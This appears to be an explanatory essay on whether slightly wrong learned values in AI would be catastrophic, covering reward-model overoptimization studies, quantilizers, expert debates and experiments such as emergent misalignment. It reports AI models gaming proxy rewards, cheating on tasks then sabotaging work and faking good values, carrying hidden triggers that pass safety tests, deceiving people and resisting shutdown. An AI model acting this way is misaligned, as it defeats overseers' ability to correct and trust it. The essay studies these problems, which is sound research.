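A general guarantee also holds when the true value is a weighted sum of attributes that are never negative. If the AI gets every weight right to within 10%, it will achieve at least 0.9/1.1, or about 82%, of the best possible value, by much the same argument as for the 2*e* limit. This is true no matter how hard it optimizes or how many galaxies it controls. The guarantee fails if the sum also includes something bad, such as suffering. A world with a great deal of both happiness and suffering could be good by the AI's weights and bad by ours, even if the weights are almost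 the same.

### The errors that training might produce

The theorems about spikes and trade-offs prove that bad proxies exist. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that this does not show how likely training is to produce one, and they call their own spiked proxy "not particularly natural". Some evidence suggests that neural networks tend to learn simple functions, which might make an arbitrary spike unlikely. But how simple a function is depends on the language used to describe it, and nobody knows which language best fits the training process. To estimate the risk, we need to know what kinds of errors training produces.

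The mistakes may be random. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies this case in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where developers fit a reward model to people's judgments and then train a language model to earn high rewards, with a penalty for straying far from its original behavior. The reward is the true value of an answer plus some error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential curve, the language model can earn an enormous average reward by occasionally producing an answer with a gigantic error. Its behavior otherwise hardly changes, so the penalty is almost zero, and its answers are on average no better than before.

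Light-tailed errors, whose extremes are much rarer, can be harmless. If the true value is also light-tailed, has no upper limit and is independent of the error, it grows without bound as developers relax the penalty. The two open-source reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked mostly light-tailed, but the researchers doubt that error and value are independent in practice. Without independence, the true value may not keep growing. Kwa and colleagues describe a reward model that is right on average at every level of quality and makes errors only about middling answers. The answers with the highest rewards are then middling ones that happened to be overrated, so selecting harder for reward eventually brings no improvement over an average answer.

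Other mistakes are systematic. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who dislikes vegetables but chooses them over ice cream for her health. An AI that learns from her choices may conclude that she enjoys vegetables. Common methods of learning rewards tend to make this mistake because they treat a choice as evidence of what someone finds rewarding now, when it may reflect what they expect to gain later.

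Their model shows how much harm the confusion can do. An agent waits in an ordinary state, passes through an unpleasant intermediate step with a reward of −1, briefly reaches a goal with a large reward, and then has to wait again. Suppose the goal is worth 1,000 and each wait lasts about 100 steps, so the cycle earns about 10 per step. Now suppose the learned reward for the intermediate step is 50, a twentieth of the goal's value. Under the learned reward, staying at that step forever earns 50 per step, while the full cycle still earns about 10. The AI therefore stays there and receives a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result.

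This is consistent with the 2*e* limit. The error at the intermediate step is 51, so the limit allows a loss of up to 102 per step, about ten times what the best policy could earn. An error that is small relative to the highest reward possible in a single step may still be large relative to the highest average reward any policy can achieve.

The theorem covers only this three-state example, but Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever great rewards come rarely and the AI can linger somewhere that is promising but unrewarding. An agent that learned the video game Montezuma's Revenge from human feedback climbed a ladder on the way to a key and then stayed on the top rung. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist that earns reward whenever a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder resists an urge for a minute. It might keep assigning one-minute exercises and never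 cure anyone. In *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) suggests that an AI should keep learning what people want while it acts, just as the genie could have asked King Midas whether he wanted his food to turn to gold.

### Optimizing less

If nobody can rule out a spike in an AI's values, another option is to build an AI that won't search so hard for it. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes Jessica Taylor's proposal for such an AI, called a quantilizer. The quantilizer starts with a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take and how likely each one is. It ranks these actions by its own goal and picks at random from, say, the top 10%. No action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so the expected harm is at most ten times as high. If a human signaller would cause a crash once in a million decisions, the quantilizer would do so at most once in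 100,000, even if it rated crashes above everything else.

A quantilizer's safety depends heavily on the base distribution. In the railway example with four equally likely outcomes, a quantilizer that picked from the top 25% would choose the crash every time. Small risks also add up. Over 100,000 decisions, the human signaller would have about a 10% chance of causing at least one crash, and the quantilizer could have a 63% chance. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Quantilizers are also least reassuring for the tasks where people would most want a superhuman AI. If only one in a billion plans a person might try would cure a disease, a quantilizer selective enough to find a cure reliably could also make a disastrous plan up to a billion times more likely.

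## How close the values of trained AI models come

Yudkowsky's three minds each lack a whole value, as if someone had listed everything people care about and forgotten an item. In 2019 Katja Grace argued that machine learning tends to make a different kind of mistake. A person describing a face in words may forget to mention nostrils, whereas a model trained on photographs will usually draw faces with nostrils, even if it is a little wrong about faces in general. Grace suspected that learned values would go wrong in this milder way, and that the resulting future might still be a wondrous utopia, though not the best one possible.

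Grace also doubted that an AI would take over suddenly. If AIs gain influence gradually, people can keep correcting them, and much depends on whether the corrections keep pace.

### The most catlike image

The AI researcher Rohin Shah shared Grace's doubts. Wentworth had objected that we don't know how to measure the distance between two sets of values. Shah replied that machine learning is good at learning such measures. Simple mathematical rules for recognizing objects or speech would also break easily, yet neural networks do both well. He attributed their stranger mistakes to limited data, and predicted that a model that could also touch and interact with things would learn roughly the human concept of a tree.

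Wentworth agreed about trees but did not expect the same for values, which nobody knows how to define precisely. An AI can make excellent predictions using concepts that differ from ours, and we would have no reliable way to tell whether they differ. Wentworth compared this to building the world's largest bridge, which no careful engineer would assume is safe just because smaller bridges had stood.

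Shah answered that he was predicting what would probably happen, not offering a guarantee. His prediction could be right even if nobody could confirm it beforehand, but whoever had to decide whether to switch the AI on would have to do so without that confirmation. He also granted that things could well go badly if an AI's learned values stayed fixed while its abilities grew, but he expected the AI to go on learning.

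Another participant in the discussion proposed finding the image that a classifier rates as most catlike and checking whether it looks like a cat. If it does, perhaps the world that an AI's learned values rate highest would look good to us too. In practice, a simple search for the image that most strongly activates part of a network usually produces noise and meaningless patterns, even when the network labels ordinary photographs well.

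Simple arithmetic shows how a network can do both. Suppose a classifier adds up evidence from 10,000 pixels, and changing a pixel's brightness raises or lowers the score by the same amount. Cats typically score 100 points higher than dogs. If every pixel varies at random by 0.1, most of the changes cancel out and the score typically moves by about 10, which is too little to turn a dog into a cat. But a search can choose the direction of each change so that they all move the score the same way, for a total of 1,000. Pixels in ordinary photographs almost never line up like this, so we can learn very little about the classifier's maximum from its accuracy on them.

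The test may be harsher than the real problem. Carlsmith points out that if you ask a current AI system for a maximally catlike image, you get quite a reasonable cat. He is unsure which method is right, since people don't necessarily know what would taste best to them either. An image generator also has an easier job than an extreme optimizer, because it produces something typical of what it has seen rather than searching for the highest score. Grace's comparison with faces is therefore most reassuring about AIs that use their values in the same way.

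### Knowing what people value

By 2023 language models could discuss good and bad outcomes much as people do. Matthew Barnett argued that this should change some minds. MIRI's researchers, as he read them, had expected that it would be very hard to get a machine to reproduce human judgments of value, and he argued that GPT-4 could already do it about as well as most people. Anyone could describe a plan to the model and ask whether people would be happy with the result. Barnett did not say that MIRI had thought reproducing human judgments was the whole problem, or that GPT-4 had solved alignment.

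The usual reply is that knowing what people value is different from caring about it. A con artist may understand a victim's hopes perfectly and still not care about them. Barnett's critics said they had always expected a superintelligent AI to understand human values, and that the hard part was getting it to act on them.

Barnett's point could still matter even if this reply is right, because developers can use a model's judgments to train another AI if those judgments are good. But the judgments would then be a proxy, and the second AI may find plans that the first model rates too highly. GPT-4 agrees with people about outcomes they commonly describe, but this is only modest evidence that it would judge well the strange outcomes a powerful optimizer might find.

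Carlsmith thinks that understanding something also makes caring about it more likely. Natural selection could not have given our ancestors a desire for genetic fitness as such, because nobody had that concept until recently. Language models learn what honesty and helpfulness mean from human writing before developers train them to be honest and helpful, so this training can build on concepts the models already have.

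Yudkowsky and Soares accept part of this in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book. They write that, in principle, nobody has to list every human value. An AI could aim at whatever people are trying to do, or would be trying to do if they were wiser and knew more. The AI would still need the right idea of who "people" are and what they are trying to do. They think humanity could one day meet this challenge, but not with present methods.

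### How far a learned reward can be trusted

Some experiments measure what happens when a system optimizes a learned proxy. The classic study is Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human judgments are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to imitate it. Finally, they optimized a language model's answers for the smaller models' scores.

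The true reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy's score kept climbing. When the system simply generated *n* answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score, the true reward closely followed the formula

*R* = *d*(α − β*d*).

Here *d* is the square root of a standard measure of how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's original behavior. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. True reward peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at *d* = α/β.

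With this method, going twice as far requires choosing from vastly more answers, because the measure under the square root, log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, grows slowly. If the peak came when choosing the best of 1,000 answers, the return to the starting level would come at about 50 billion answers, according to the formula. Gao and colleagues tested up to 60,000 answers. Reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself, can move much further from the original behavior.

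Larger reward models and more data both gave better results. The researchers also compared language models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model's true reward peaked after it had moved about the same distance, and the gap between proxy and true reward was almost the same. So, at least at these sizes, the more capable model did not exploit the proxy's errors more. But those errors could not have been independent bell-curve noise, because the true reward would have kept rising if they were.

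In a follow-up, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias tested how much more data would help. They used a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest true reward that selection could reach, using up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. This peak grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the relationship were exact, going from 600 comparisons to 360,000 would raise the peak by only about 41%.

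The trend held when the researchers added noise that reversed about a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fit the results nearly as well, but growth in proportion to the data did not fit at all. The accompanying theory implies that the safe amount of optimization also grows only with the logarithm of the data. This is discouraging for efforts to make a proxy safe for extreme optimization by collecting more human judgments.

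Optimizing an imperfect proxy does not always make true reward rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount. It still ranks the answers correctly, so optimizing it does no harm. The paper also cites Khalaf and colleagues (2025), who found conditions under which true reward rises throughout, falls from the start, or falls and then recovers. The outcome depends on whether the proxy's errors favor the answers that optimization selects. In an experiment by Wahi (2026), an automated change to a prompt raised a score for the quality of a model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model had only picked up the expected wording and was no more precise at finding defects.

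These studies confirm that learned proxies can fail under optimization pressure, but their worst possible outcome is a bad answer, so they provide little evidence about whether the world that slightly wrong values rank highest would be worthless. The answers also come from language models that already write sensibly, which makes the search much narrower than one over all possible arrangements of matter.

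### Values that change together

Fragility is most worrying if training can remove one value and leave the others in place. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) suggests that the values of current models are more closely connected than that. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. None of the examples concerned ethics or politics, but the model began to praise Nazis, give malicious advice and declare that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers to selected questions about 20% of the time, while the original model never did.

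*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and one version of the open model Qwen. It did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the user had asked for insecure code for educational purposes. In the second case the code was just as flawed, so the models seem to have learned something about what sort of assistant would give people flawed code without telling them.

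MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic similarly found in 2025 that models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to sabotage work and pretend to have good values. When the researchers' instructions allowed cheating, the models still cheated but did not go on to the wider misconduct.

In a mailing-list post, *Even Eliezer Yudkowsky says this is good news!* (2025), John Clark quotes Yudkowsky as calling the insecure-code result "*possibly* the best AI news of 2025 so far", because it suggests that good things are becoming tangled up with one another in a "central preference vector". If so, teaching a model to behave well in one area may improve its behavior in many others.

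The same connections could make alignment harder, because a careless batch of training data might damage far more than the skill it was meant to teach. The damage may also be hard to see. Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary of an interview with Owain Evans, who worked on the insecure-code experiment, describes models that pass standard safety tests but misbehave when a conversation contains a hidden trigger, such as a mention of the sea. In another of Evans's projects, a model that had been taught to like owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers came to like owls too, even though the researchers had filtered out references associated with owls.

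If these connections mean that values tend to succeed or fail together, a model seems less likely to have almost every human value but lack boredom, and more likely to fail on most values at once. In the phone-number analogy, fewer attempts would get nine digits right and still fail because one was wrong. But this holds only if the connections persist as AIs grow more capable. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call the finding a positive but minor update. They think it may make relatively weak AIs more useful than they had expected, but doubt that it helps much once AIs become dangerous.

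### What models choose when asked

Another way to compare an AI's values with ours is to ask it to choose between outcomes. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked language models which outcome they preferred in each of many pairs, then looked for a single scale of value that would explain the answers. Larger models were more consistent, so one scale explained more of their choices.

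Some of the implied trade-offs were ones few developers would have intended. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives, and its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. An AI that ran the world by these trade-offs would be badly misaligned, although nobody had noticed them in GPT-4o's everyday answers.

It isn't clear that the model held these values in any lasting way. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found in *Randomness, Not Representation* that small changes in how researchers present such questions can greatly change the answers. Mazeika and colleagues had made the model pick a side when comparing lives of different nationalities. When Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison and let GPT-4o answer that it had no preference, it mostly treated the lives as equal.

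A forced choice can still reveal a bias, and an AI that acts in the world sometimes has to choose. But a value that disappears when a third option is added is poor evidence of a goal the AI would pursue across many situations. Instability isn't reassuring either, because if a model has no consistent way of weighing lives, more training will have to produce one, and nobody has checked what it would be.

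### Models in use

People now rely on AI agents for long tasks with little supervision, and how the agents behave on those tasks provides evidence that laboratory questions can't. Carlsmith notes that real use generally exposes models to a wider range of situations than their training did, and he takes their mostly reliable behavior as a sign that the good conduct they learned is fairly robust. This behavior is weaker evidence about how models would act with real power, because a model that has never had a chance to seize control has not shown that it would decline to.

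*reevaluating agi ruin in 2026* (2026) is less hopeful. It argues from Anthropic's own reports that the justified confidence in the alignment of the company's models is falling, and calls this a bad trend to see before models can drive their own improvement.

### Whether a near miss is likely

Yudkowsky now expects current methods to miss human values by a wide margin. In the supplement to their book, he and Soares still use the example of a mind that has every human value except a taste for novelty, but they do not consider it a plausible outcome. They argue that engineers skilled enough to give a superintelligence every other human value would almost surely be skilled enough to stop it from acting before they had finished.

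They also warn against treating good behavior as a measure of good values. An AI that acts nicely 95% of the time need not be 95% nice, because it could have many reasons for acting nicely now, and most of them might lead it to act differently once it had more options. For example, it might develop drives that resemble curiosity and a love of conservation, which observers would find humane. Given enough power, it might pursue its curiosity without being conscious and conserve a version of humanity that it had edited to suit its taste, much as conservation-minded humans might edit mosquitoes.

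Yudkowsky and Soares also don't think that a small amount of concern for people would secure us a small but pleasant share of the universe. Suppose an AI spent a billionth of its resources on "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish without safeguards until someone wished for the end of humanity. It might hold people forever to the values of the 2020s, or count nematodes as people and build a paradise for them. Yudkowsky and Soares use these examples to illustrate how many wrong ways there are to care about us. They no longer expect a near miss, but they still rely on the fragility of value to explain why a partial success would not be good enough.

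Carlsmith argues that if pessimists treat a chatbot's bizarre behavior as evidence that alignment is hard, they should also treat the many times that models behave well in unfamiliar situations as evidence that it is easier. He observed in 2025 that when models deceived people or resisted shutdown, they mostly did so for recognizable reasons, such as finishing a task or trying to be harmless. He had not seen a worrying case of an AI going rogue for a truly alien goal, though he said this could change fast.

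Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that an AI would have little occasion to show such a goal until it could achieve it. Carlsmith thinks researchers can make some progress on the question before then. They could train models to choose well among one range of options, test them on very different options, and measure how often and how badly the models go wrong.
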